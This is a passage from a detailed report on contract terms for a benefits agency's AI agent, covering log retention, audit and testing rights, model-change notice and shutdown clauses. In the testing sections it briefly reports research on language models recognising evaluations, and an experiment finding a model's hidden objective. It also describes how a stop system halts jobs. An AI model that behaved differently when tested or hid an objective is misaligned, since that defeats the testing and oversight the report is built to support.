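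Both European texts limit the duty to keep logs to those under a party's control. Article 19 puts the six-month minimum on the provider, and Article 26 puts it on the customer. But in a vendor-hosted service, the cloud company's records may be outside both parties' control. Under the model clauses, control depends on the agreement, so the agency can solve part of this problem by stating in the contract that the vendor controls, and must keep, every listed record it is technically able to capture.

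The model clauses let the customer choose the file format in which it receives data sets, but apparently not logs of live claims, because they define data sets as those used to develop the system. A vendor could therefore hand over four years of logs in a format that only its own software can read. The contract should specify the format and require a trial export before launch. The clauses also do not expressly require the vendor to destroy its copies of the logs after handover, although Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to delete or return it when the service ends, as the customer chooses.

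GSA initially proposed stricter content requirements. Its March draft required the system to summarise its intermediate steps and decision points, record which model handled a request "with accompanying rationale", and attribute sources in full, with links and excerpts. According to Zava, the final text requires the vendor to summarise intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. Zava's account mentions no rationale for routing. It also quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is consistent with the experiments on hints.

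Because the clause covers only what the system records, it partly addresses the complaint by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement that integrators cannot extract intermediate steps from a model provider. But it also lets a vendor reduce its obligations by recording less. The clause softens this a little by providing that, if a required capability is missing when the government awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and provide an interim means. Zava suggests pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing, which is the right time because the agency has much less leverage afterwards.

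A drafter also has to settle who owns the logs. GSA's March draft counted logs and metadata as government data, except for technical data, such as processing times, that revealed nothing about government use. The June redraft also included metadata, as Pullin and colleagues noted. At a July listening session, someone asked GSA to exclude system-generated metadata and logs from government-owned outputs, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information". The parties could argue over whether that phrase covers a model's version number, for example, which looks like technical information on its own but is evidence when it appears in a claimant's record. The agency can avoid the dispute by listing the log fields and stating that it owns all of them.

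### How long to keep the logs

Storage cost is a weak reason for short retention, though vendors sometimes give it. At 12 steps per claim and 8 KB per step, each claim produces 96 KB of logs, and 500,000 claims produce 48 GB a year. If cloud storage costs €0.02 per gigabyte per month, a year's logs cost about €1 a month to keep. Scanned documents could make the logs a hundred times larger, which would raise the storage cost to €96 a month, compared with a monthly fee of €100,000.

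How long errors take to surface matters more. A claimant has to receive the refusal, find advice and appeal, and someone has to notice that the agent was at fault. Suppose this takes 60 days on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. If the vendor deletes logs after T days, the share of errors that surface too late is e^(−T/60). The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that a tenth of errors take 600 days on average to surface and the rest still average 60.

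| Retention | Errors that surface too late | People affected a year, out of 500 | Too late if a tenth of errors surface slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 303 | 64% |
| 90 days | 22% | 112 | 29% |
| 180 days | 5% | 25 | 12% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 1 | 6% |
| 2 years | Almost none | 0 | 3% |

Under the simple assumption, the Act's six-month minimum looks adequate. It looks less adequate if some people take much longer to appeal, which is probably the case, since some learn that a refusal was wrong only when a court or a journalist exposes a pattern. The agency has no data on these delays before launch, so it could start with a long retention period and shorten it once it has a year of appeals to measure.

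The figures also understate the value of old logs because they are calculated for each error separately. When one appeal reveals the double counting, the agency will want to find everyone else it affected. If the fault has caused two refusals every working day and is discovered after 60 days, about 82 people have lost their benefits. With 30-day retention, the agency could identify only the most recent 41 from the log.

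### The case for deletion

The strongest argument for deleting logs is that it protects the people whose data they contain. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and the chance that the data might be useful one day is a weak justification for keeping it. A thief who copied a 30-day log would get about 41,000 claims, while a two-year log would contain a million. In a long contract, the agency must therefore justify the model clauses' rule that the vendor keeps logs for the whole agreement, because the agency decides why and how the vendor processes the data.

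Secrecy is another reason, because even a log without names can show which cases an agency investigates and what triggers its fraud checks. GSA's final clause addresses this risk in its definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support material inferences about its nonpublic activities. Vendors have secrets too, since system instructions can take months of engineering work. They can reasonably ask the agency to keep these instructions confidential, but not to do without them.

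The contract can resolve much of this conflict by setting different retention periods for different fields. Model versions, system instructions and the register of changes contain little or no personal data, so the vendor can keep them for the life of the system. The application and the refusal letter are normally already in the agency's case file. Tool calls and retrieved documents are harder to handle. A sensible starting point is to keep them for a year, or until the appeal deadline if that is later, and to pause deletion for any claim in dispute. After that, the vendor could remove the claimant's details and keep the decision, version, time and hash until the limitation period for lawsuits expires, which takes three years or more in many European countries.

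Developers' standard retention periods are much shorter and serve a different purpose. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the prompts and replies that business customers sent through its API, the interface for other companies' software, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. In mid-2025, Anthropic's standard period for business API traffic was also 30 days, but it could keep content it had flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Both offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and replies after processing them. Developers revise these terms often, so the agency should attach the version in force at signature and require notice of changes.

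The agency can keep logs for a long period even if the developer keeps none. The developer's copy is for its own use and gives the agency no practical way to investigate an appeal. However, zero retention leaves no independent copy to check against the integrator's log, which makes the hashes more important.

A court order can also override a promise to delete logs. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. According to the company, the order affected most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers who used the API with zero retention. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025,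 but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

A clause promising the agency that "the vendor will delete all data within 30 days" is weaker than it sounds, because a court can order the vendor to preserve stored data. A court cannot obtain data that a developer never stored. The contract can require the vendor to tell the agency promptly about any preservation order, where the law allows, and to keep the affected data separate from other data.

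### Horizon and the price of asking

A complete log is of little use if the customer has to limit its requests for it. The UK Post Office had this problem with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for Post Office branches from 1999. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, in cases that drew on Horizon data.

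Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions that could help to test whether a shortfall was real. The contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make for this data each year (for years, the limit was 720), and there was a charge for further requests. Investigators often pursued sub-postmasters on the basis of less detailed reports. Even the detailed data could be misleading, as Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, found in 2013 when she examined a disputed transaction at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The records could give the impression that the sub-postmaster had reversed the transaction, when Horizon had done so automatically. A field that unambiguously identified who or what had made the reversal would have settled the question.

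If 2,500 of the agency's claimants appeal in a year, a quota of 720 requests would cover 29% of the appeals. Staff would have to guess which appeals needed the evidence, and the vendor would earn a fee for each request beyond the quota. The agency's contract should let its staff search and export the log directly, with no limit or charge for disputed decisions. If the vendor must retrieve older records by hand, the contract should set a deadline in working days that falls well before the appeal hearing. It should also let the agency give the claimant the same record that its own lawyers receive.

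## Audit and testing rights, before and after a model change

Logs record how the agent handled past claims. The benefits agency can learn little from them about how the next version will treat claimants, or whether the vendor's staff follow the security rules in the contract. To find out, the agency needs an audit right, which is a contractual right to inspect the vendor or test the system, either itself or through an independent auditor.

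Contracts often grant "audit rights" in a single sentence, although the phrase covers three separate permissions. A right to documents lets the agency read what the vendor has written down, such as test reports and security policies. A right of inspection lets the agency's auditor visit the vendor, question staff and check whether those documents are accurate. A right to test lets the agency send claims it chooses to the live agent and see what it decides. An inspector might discover that engineers share an administrator password, which a test could not reveal. But the inspector would probably miss the double counting of salaries, because it shows up only when someone submits a claim with two part-time jobs. A test that included such a claim could catch it.

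The EU model clauses are stronger on inspection and the GSA clause is stronger on testing, so a drafter should borrow from both.

### The audit article in the EU model clauses

Article 20 of the European Commission's full form requires the vendor to hand over, on first request, all the information needed to show that it complies with the clauses. The vendor must also cooperate in an audit by explaining how it manages risks, making staff available for interviews and opening its premises. The agency may audit once each calendar year or in relation to any substantial modification of the system, and it may assign all or part of the audit to an independent auditor.

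The audit ends with a report, and the agency may publish the conclusions. If the agency finds defects, it sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default, so the agency can use the remedies in the main agreement without another warning.

The agency pays the auditor and pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs. It owes the vendor nothing if the audit reveals that the vendor failed to perform its obligations. If the auditor charges €50,000 and the vendor €15,000, an audit costs about 5% of the agency's annual fee, enough for a small agency to put it off. Under the current wording, even a trivial failure, such as an out-of-date manual, cancels the vendor's fee. Vendors will probably ask to limit this to material failures, and the agency can safely agree. It should keep the sentence that forbids the vendor from suspending its obligations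 during a fee dispute.

The repair duty appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when the vendor fails to comply with "the obligations under this article", which is the article on audits. Read literally, the article would not require a vendor that cooperated fully with the auditors to repair an agent that miscounts salaries. A court might well read the duty more broadly, because the audit report must cover compliance with the whole agreement, but the agency can remove the doubt by replacing "this article" with "these clauses".

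The clauses define a substantial modification as a change that the vendor did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. A vendor could therefore list future model updates as planned changes and swap the model without giving the agency an extra audit. Even after an unplanned change, the agency would have to show that the change affected compliance, and it may need the audit to do so. A list of audit triggers would work better, and could include any new model version, any edit to the instructions that bears on eligibility, and any new tool or data source.

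The full form also requires the vendor to test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and to run the tests in the agency's own environment if the agency asks. After delivery, the vendor must keep its risk management up to date, but the clauses do not expressly let the agency test the live system itself whenever it wants.

### Choosing the light form

An agency can lose even these rights if it starts from the light form. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement-law scholar at the University of Bristol, reviewed the 2025 version of the clauses in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* and found that hardly anything had changed since the first version. He had warned in 2023 that the light form had no default terms on audits, corrective action, quality management or conformity assessment, so a buyer using it would have to know the full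 form to notice what was missing. He also warned that public buyers might choose the light form strategically if the final AI Act let companies assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

The Act as adopted partly allows such self-assessment. It has a fixed list of high-risk uses, but a provider can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it only prepares work for a human decision. That exception does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that evaluates claimants' incomes almost certainly profiles them. The benefits agency therefore has no good reason to choose the light form, although it still could, since both forms are voluntary.

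Sanchez-Graells's other complaint also affects audits under the full form. The annex that should state the required level of accuracy is blank, and he doubts that many public buyers have the skills to fill it in. If the contract sets no error limit, an auditor who finds that the agent wrongly refuses one claim in 200 can't call that a breach. The agency should fill in a number and the method for measuring it. The arithmetic later in this section gives a way to choose both.

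### Testing under the GSA clause and audits under DORA

The March draft of GSA's clause allowed the government to run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. The vendor had to provide the interfaces for these tests. The parties to an individual order could renegotiate the terms on model changes but not the testing right. The draft gave the government access only to "existing commercial documentation", so vendors did not have to write anything new, and it included no right to visit the vendor or interview its staff.

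The final text keeps the testing right. Zava reports that this right covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for its users, but that the vendor now has to use only best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), vendors must still hand over some testing methods on request.

Testing the deployed system matters because the bare model could get excellent results in a vendor's demonstration on a separate connection while the agent that claimants use miscounts their pay. Zava recommends trying the testing route during the pilot. The agency should also have the vendor confirm in writing that tests don't count as misuse, because thousands of near-identical claims sent in an hour can look like an attack and trigger a supplier's abuse filters.

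The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025, and Article 30 lists terms that their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the customer, its appointed auditor and the regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier may not use other contract terms to limit those rights in practice. It must also cooperate when the customer has to run penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

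| | EU model clauses, full form | GSA clause | DORA, critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | All information needed to show compliance | Existing documents that show compliance (March draft) | Copies of relevant documents, taken on site |
| Inspection | Interviews and site visits, once a year or in relation to a substantial modification | None in the March draft | Unrestricted, for the customer, its auditor and the regulator |
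| Testing | By the vendor before delivery | By the government, at any time, on the live system | Penetration tests |
| Cost of an audit | Customer pays its auditor, and also the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach | Not stated in the March draft | Left to the parties |

DORA does not apply to a benefits agency, and it covers security and continuity rather than the accuracy of an AI system's answers, but it is still useful in negotiations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer financial customers contract terms written for DORA, so if an agency's cloud company says on-site audits are impossible, the agency can ask for the wording that banks already get.

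### Why vendors offer certificates instead

Vendors usually respond to an audit request by offering a certificate or an auditor's report they already have. A common one is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls over areas such as security worked over several months. In the United States, vendors may also point to an authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services.

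Providers have good reasons to resist customer audits. Many customers share the same machines, so an auditor inspecting one customer's data may see another's. Audits are also costly. If a cloud company had 5,000 business customers and each used a yearly audit right, the company would host about 20 audits every working day. An AI system's instructions and safeguards can be trade secrets, and an auditor may work for a competitor the following year.

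BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, made similar arguments about testing in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). It objected that GSA's June redraft did not limit the scope, frequency or method of the government's tests. It said such tests could disrupt services, expose trade secrets and duplicate FedRAMP, and that many software platforms had no way to let a customer run automated tests. BSA wanted agencies to rely on public benchmarks, give notice and test less often. It also asked GSA to accept FedRAMP packages and SOC 2 reports as valid attestations from the companies behind a vendor.

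On security, the agency can accept much of this. A competent accounting firm will examine a data centre better than a benefits office could, so the office gains little by repeating the work. But the agency should read the whole report, including its scope and list of exceptions, because a certificate may cover one product or region and leave out the service the agency uses. Similarly, the detailed EU rules under DORA allow financial companies to use certificates and other people's audit reports, and to share the cost of a joint audit with other customers, but for critical functions they may not rely on certificates and reports alone over time. Benefits agencies that use the same vendor could also pool an audit.

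None of these certificates measures whether the agent refuses the right claims, so the agency needs its own tests of the agent's decisions. A SOC 2 report could show no problems on the day the agent started counting salaries twice, because the faulty update went through the proper approval steps and nobody broke into the system.

BSA's objection to secret tests is harder to answer. It argued that vendors cannot build a product to meet specifications they never see. But a vendor that has the test questions can tune its system to them, and published questions often end up in the training data for later models. GSA partly accommodated the vendors. Its March draft did not require the government to disclose its tests, but BSA says the June redraft makes an exception when the government takes adverse action.

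A fair compromise is to publish the scoring rules, the kinds of claims in the test and the pass mark, but keep the individual claims secret. When the agent fails, the agency shows the vendor the claims the agent got wrong, so the vendor can dispute the result or find the fault. The agency then replaces those claims with new ones.

### What an auditor can learn from outside

Most customers can test an AI system only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs, which auditors call black-box access. This works well for many of the agency's questions. For example, a tester can check whether postcodes affect decisions by submitting pairs of claims that are identical except for the postcode and counting how often the outcomes differ. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but someone has to think of testing postcodes.

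*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out what an independent auditor would need in order to assess the companies that develop the most advanced models. It proposes four levels of assurance, and the auditor can be more confident in the conclusions at higher levels. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months. At this level, the auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning, sees the numerical scores behind its choice of words, and can switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. The auditor also gets safety documents, records of management decisions, information on earlier incidents, parts of the training data and interviews with staff.

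The next level takes at least several months and adds unredacted safety documents, some continuous monitoring, and partial access to the system's internals, known as grey-box access.

Even the lowest level goes well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. If the agency tests through the same connection that its caseworkers use, it sees one version of the model with all filters on. It can measure how often that version fails on the test claims, but it can't tell whether the developer already knows about the fault from another customer, or whether a filter is hiding a problem that will return when someone changes the filter.

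A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much internal access helps. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. One failed team is weak evidence, and a benefits agent is more likely to have an ordinary bug than a hidden objective. But the worst faults in the agency's system will also be ones that nobody thought to test for.

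The agency is too small a customer to send its own auditors into the developer. It can ask for the developer's published safety documents and any independent audit report, including how much access the auditors had. It can reasonably insist on internal access to the part that the integrator built, where the double counting would probably be found. That includes the system instructions, the filters, the code that connects the agent to the payroll database and the list of known faults.

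### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agency tests the agent on 3,000 claims drawn at random from past cases with known correct outcomes, and the agent wrongly refuses none of them. If the agent's true rate of wrongful refusals is p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 0.1% or more, so the test supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

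With the agency's 500,000 claims a year, a rate just under 0.1% still allows almost 500 wrongful refusals annually.

| Random tests | Wrongful refusals found | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | People affected a year, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 790 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 50 |

When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good estimate of the highest plausible error rate. A drafter can also start with the error rate the agency will tolerate and calculate how many tests the contract should require. If the agency will tolerate at most 50 wrongful refusals a year, it needs 30,000 tests without an error, which is as many claims as it receives in 15 working days. A clause that requires "testing on a representative sample" without giving a number could be satisfied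 by 300 tests.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find faults that affect a small group. Suppose 2% of claimants have two part-time jobs and the double counting pushes one in 20 of them over the income limit. That affects one claim in a thousand overall, the same rate as before. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 60 from people with two jobs and have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal. The agency would have the same chance if it tested only 60 claims, all from people with two jobs.

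So the contract should provide for both kinds of test. Random claims give an unbiased estimate of the overall fault rate, including faults that nobody predicted. Targeted claims take much less testing to find faults where experienced caseworkers expect them, such as in claims involving irregular pay, shared custody, foreign documents or recent rule changes. The agency should not mix the two when it calculates a fault rate, because a test set full of difficult claims will overstate how often the agent fails.

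### Systems that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the agent treats test claims like real ones. A dishonest vendor could break that assumption by sending claims from the agency's test account to a better and more expensive model. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and to limit pollution fully only during those tests.

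With language models, this can happen without anyone cheating. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for human reviewers. OpenAI's system card for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

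Invented benefit claims tend to be recognisable as tests because they have round incomes, tidy documents and addresses that don't exist. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and a routine claim gives it little reason to. The agency can still make its tests more realistic by building them from real past claims with the personal details changed, and submitting them through ordinary caseworker accounts at the usual pace. It then needs matching entries in the payroll database, or the agent will find no record of these people and the test will fail for the wrong reason.

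The agency can avoid the problem by having caseworkers review a random sample of real decisions afterwards. The agent cannot recognise this as a test because the review happens after it has decided the claims. The vendor only has to provide access to the logs. However, the review finds errors only after they have reached claimants, so it cannot replace testing before launch.

### Fixed versions and notice of changes

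All these results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. If the developer replaces the model a month later, the agency has to repeat the tests, so its contract also needs to control model changes.

The simplest control is to fix the model version. Developers commonly give each release a dated name, and a customer can ask for that exact release instead of whichever is newest. The contract should name the release and forbid the vendor to switch without the agency's written approval. This holds the model's weights constant, but the integrator's instructions, the filters and the software that runs the model can still change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the models. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting.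 The agency should therefore repeat a small set of tests every week, even when nobody has announced a change.

Staying on a fixed version also has drawbacks. The agency keeps the old model's faults, and a successor may well make fewer mistakes. Security repairs sometimes can't wait for a committee, so the contract can let the vendor make an urgent repair first if it tells the agency the same day, describes the change and keeps the previous version ready to restore.

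When a developer retires a model, the agency needs notice and time to test the successor while the old version is still running. GSA's March draft set a minimum overlap of 30 calendar days for major releases and 15 for minor ones. According to Zava, the final text keeps those periods but still requires the vendor only to make "reasonable efforts" to provide them, so the overlap is not guaranteed. A private contract can offer stronger protection by barring the vendor from moving live claims to the successor until the agency has had its 30 days.

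The final text includes a further concession for cases where another company controls the model's retirement. The vendor must then pass on the notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available.

Zava gives an example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that used the full five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, with 54 days left. If it then needed four weeks to adapt its instructions to the recommended successor, the customer would have had 26 days for testing, less than the 30 that GSA asks for, even though nobody had missed a deadline. The contract should therefore start the testing window when the agency can first use the complete agent with the new model. OpenAI had also scheduled its Evals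 tools, which customers used to run tests, to shut down on 30 November. An agency that relied on them would have had to rebuild its testing method while it was testing.

GSA's clause separately requires the vendor to report changes that make a system worse, even if the model name stays the same. Will quotes the final wording, which covers any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The vendor has seven calendar days to report a change after identifying it. If an update raises the share of claims with an error from 1% to 2%, the vendor might notice after 20 working days and take another week to report it. By then the agent would have processed 50,000 claims and made about 500 extra errors.

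The word "material" also lets the vendor judge its own update. The agency can replace it with a measurable criterion, such as any rise in wrongful refusals on an agreed set of test claims, and require the vendor to run that set before each release. It should also ask for advance notice of every planned change, whether or not the vendor thinks it harmful.

### Testing the successor in time

Whether 15 or 30 days is long enough depends on how the agency compares the two versions. Suppose the old version makes some kind of error, not necessarily a wrongful refusal, in 1% of claims, and the agency wants to know if the new one makes errors in 2%. It gives each version a different random sample and has caseworkers check every decision. It will accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 2%. The number of claims it needs for each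 version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.02, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two risks. The result is about 2,300 claims per version, or 4,600 in all. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 767 hours. A window of 15 calendar days contains at most 11 working days, so the agency needs nine people who do nothing else for eight hours a day. In a 30-day window, it needs five.

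The method is impractical for rarer errors. A rise in wrongful refusals from 0.1% to 0.2% would hurt another 500 people a year, but to detect it the agency would need to review about 23,500 claims per version, which would take about 90 reviewers in the shorter window.

When decisions have only two outcomes, the agency can test the change with much less staff time by running the same claims through both versions and having staff check only those on which the versions disagree. When the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the claim can't show which is better. If the new version corrects half of the old one's mistakes but adds enough new ones to raise wrongful decisions from 1% to 2%, the versions will disagree on 2% of claims. Running about 1,600 claims then gives the same 80% chance of detecting the rise, and staff have to check only about 32 of them, which takes a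 little over five hours.

To test for the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the agency would need to compare decisions on about 16,000 claims, but again check only about 32 disagreements. The log already contains the old version's decisions on those claims, so only the successor has to process them, which costs €3,200 in model use at €0.20 per claim. The vendor can replay past claims or run the successor in shadow mode, where it decides live claims alongside the old version but nobody acts on its decisions. In shadow mode, 16,000 claims take eight working days, which fits into a 15-day window if the agency starts at once.

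This comparison can't detect mistakes that both versions make, so the agency still needs claims with known answers to measure the overall error rate. It also works less well for refusal letters, because two versions will nearly always word them differently. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the old version will sometimes give different answers to the same claim. Running it twice on a few thousand of the claims shows how much of the disagreement between versions is due to chance.

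The agency has to prepare the claims, the scoring rules and the reviewers before any notice arrives. Without its own tests, as Zava puts it, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". The contract also has to state what happens if the successor fails. The old version could stay in use until its retirement date while the vendor makes repairs. If the repairs don't work by then, the claims could go to caseworkers or to a second developer's model that has already passed the same tests. The agency will also want the right to suspend the agent if a live version fails.

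## Shutdown clauses: who may stop the system and how fast

Testing an update before launch catches some faults, but caseworkers will discover others while the agent is deciding claims. The benefits agency therefore needs a shutdown clause, also called a kill-switch clause, which says who may halt the agent, how fast it must halt and what replaces it. The agency is only one of several organisations that can stop the agent. A clause that covers only the agency's own power to do so leaves out shutdowns by the others, which the agency is least prepared for.

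### Who or what can stop the agent

The agency may want to stop the agent because caseworkers have noticed strange refusals. It will rarely know the cause at that point, so its right to stop the agent should not depend on proving that the vendor broke the contract.

The vendor, or a company it relies on, may stop the service because it believes the agency has broken a usage policy, because someone is attacking the service, or because a bill is overdue. The agency might learn of this only when the AI agent stops responding.

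An authority can also order a stop. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In early 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Neither order depended on a fault in a particular customer's system, so a customer with excellent logs and tests could still have lost its service. A contract can't prevent such an order, but it can require the vendor to notify the customer within hours and help it retrieve its data.

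Finally, software can stop the agent automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose the agent normally refuses 7% of claims, or about 17 or 18 an hour, and the contract requires a pause whenever it refuses 30 or more in an hour. Chance alone would cause about six false alarms in a year of 2,000 working hours. If a fault raised the refusal rate to 17%, the threshold would trigger a pause within the first hour about 99% of the time. But the double counting of salaries adds only one refusal every four hours, so the threshold would almost never detect it. Automatic stops work for large, sudden faults, but the agency still needs appeals and sample checks to find small ones.

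Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for its own research. The company halts a process unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This default is useful because an alarm that nobody answers leads to a stop. Without it, an alarm on a Friday afternoon could go unread until Monday. With the same rule, the benefits agent would process at most 125 claims between an alarm and the halt.

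### The stop button in EU law and the GSA clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A customer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. The duties in both articles are among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027.

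The European Commission's model clauses copy the stop button and the power to reverse outputs almost word for word, so an agency can already get both by contract. But the clauses don't set a maximum time to halt, name the people who may press the button, provide for anyone to take over the work or define a safe state. That term comes from industrial machinery, where it might mean that a blade has stopped turning, and its meaning for half-processed benefit claims is unclear. The parties could specify all this in an annex on human oversight, but the annex is blank and optional. The vendor has to provide oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue against any measure the annex doesn't list.

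GSA addressed shutdown through the government's rights rather than the system's design. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* explains that the March draft let the government suspend its use of a system that failed to meet the "Unbiased AI Principles". The final text, which Will quotes, drops that condition and lets the government suspend use "at any time".

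An unconditional right to suspend the agent is better for safety. If the right depends on a cause, the parties could argue about whether the cause exists while the agent continues to decide 250 claims an hour. Vendors may reasonably object that a customer might suspend on a whim and stop paying, so the agency can agree to pay the usual fee during any suspension that turns out to have been unfounded. A mistaken one-day stop would then cost the agency €4,800 in fees.

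But a right to suspend use does not by itself oblige the vendor to build a fast way to do it. A federal office could exercise the right by telling its staff to close the program, while an agent working unattended overnight keeps running. The benefits agency therefore needs both GSA's unconditional right and the European stop button, and it must itself specify how quickly the system has to stop.

### How fast a stop can work

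The best public figure for halt time comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which explains the company's central system for stopping research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's controls on its models from training to release.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output. When a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the job's next request fails. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers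 with it, every request fails until it recovers.

The 35-second figure covers OpenAI's research work, and its services for customers have separate arrangements. OpenAI also controls both the model and the software that checks each job's permission, so the agency can't simply demand the same speed from an integrator that uses another company's model. But the integrator can stop sending claims to the model without anyone's permission, so a five-minute limit is a modest requirement.

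The agent processes 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, or just over four a minute. The table shows how many more claims it decides after someone orders a stop. The last column assumes a severe fault, such as a broken link to the payroll database, that makes the agent wrongly refuse 30% of all claims.

| Time from order to halt | Further decisions | Wrongful refusals at the usual rate of one in 1,000 | Wrongful refusals during a severe fault |
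|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 2 | Almost none | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 21 | Almost none | 6 |
| 1 hour | 250 | Fewer than 1 | 75 |
| 2 working days | 4,000 | 4 | 1,200 |

A drafter who copies the notice-and-cure procedure for termination into a suspension clause can add a two-day delay by accident. The procedure is fair to a vendor that is about to lose its income from the contract. But when suspension requires two working days' written notice, 4,000 decisions that the agency already distrusts go through before the system stops.

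The gain from five minutes to 35 seconds is much smaller, about 18 claims. The total number of claims decided during a fault is

claims = 250 × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to halt)

If caseworkers need three working days to notice the fault, managers take two hours to agree on a stop and the halt takes five minutes, the agent decides about 6,520 claims before it stops. Letting the shift leader order the stop in ten minutes would reduce that number by about 460, while noticing the fault a day earlier would reduce it by 2,000. So once the vendor has agreed to a five-minute halt, the agency should use its remaining bargaining power to get better monitoring. The priorities would be different for an agent that moves money or controls equipment, because it can do irreversible damage in a few minutes.

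The agency can also make a slow stop less harmful by holding every refusal letter until the next working day. This hold is easy to build and would protect far more people than a faster stop button. Claimants hear a day later, but if the agency stops the agent in the meantime, caseworkers can withdraw the refusals before anyone receives them. In many European countries, those refusals would not yet have taken effect, because an official decision does so only when the authority notifies the person concerned.

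### Keeping the stop outside the model

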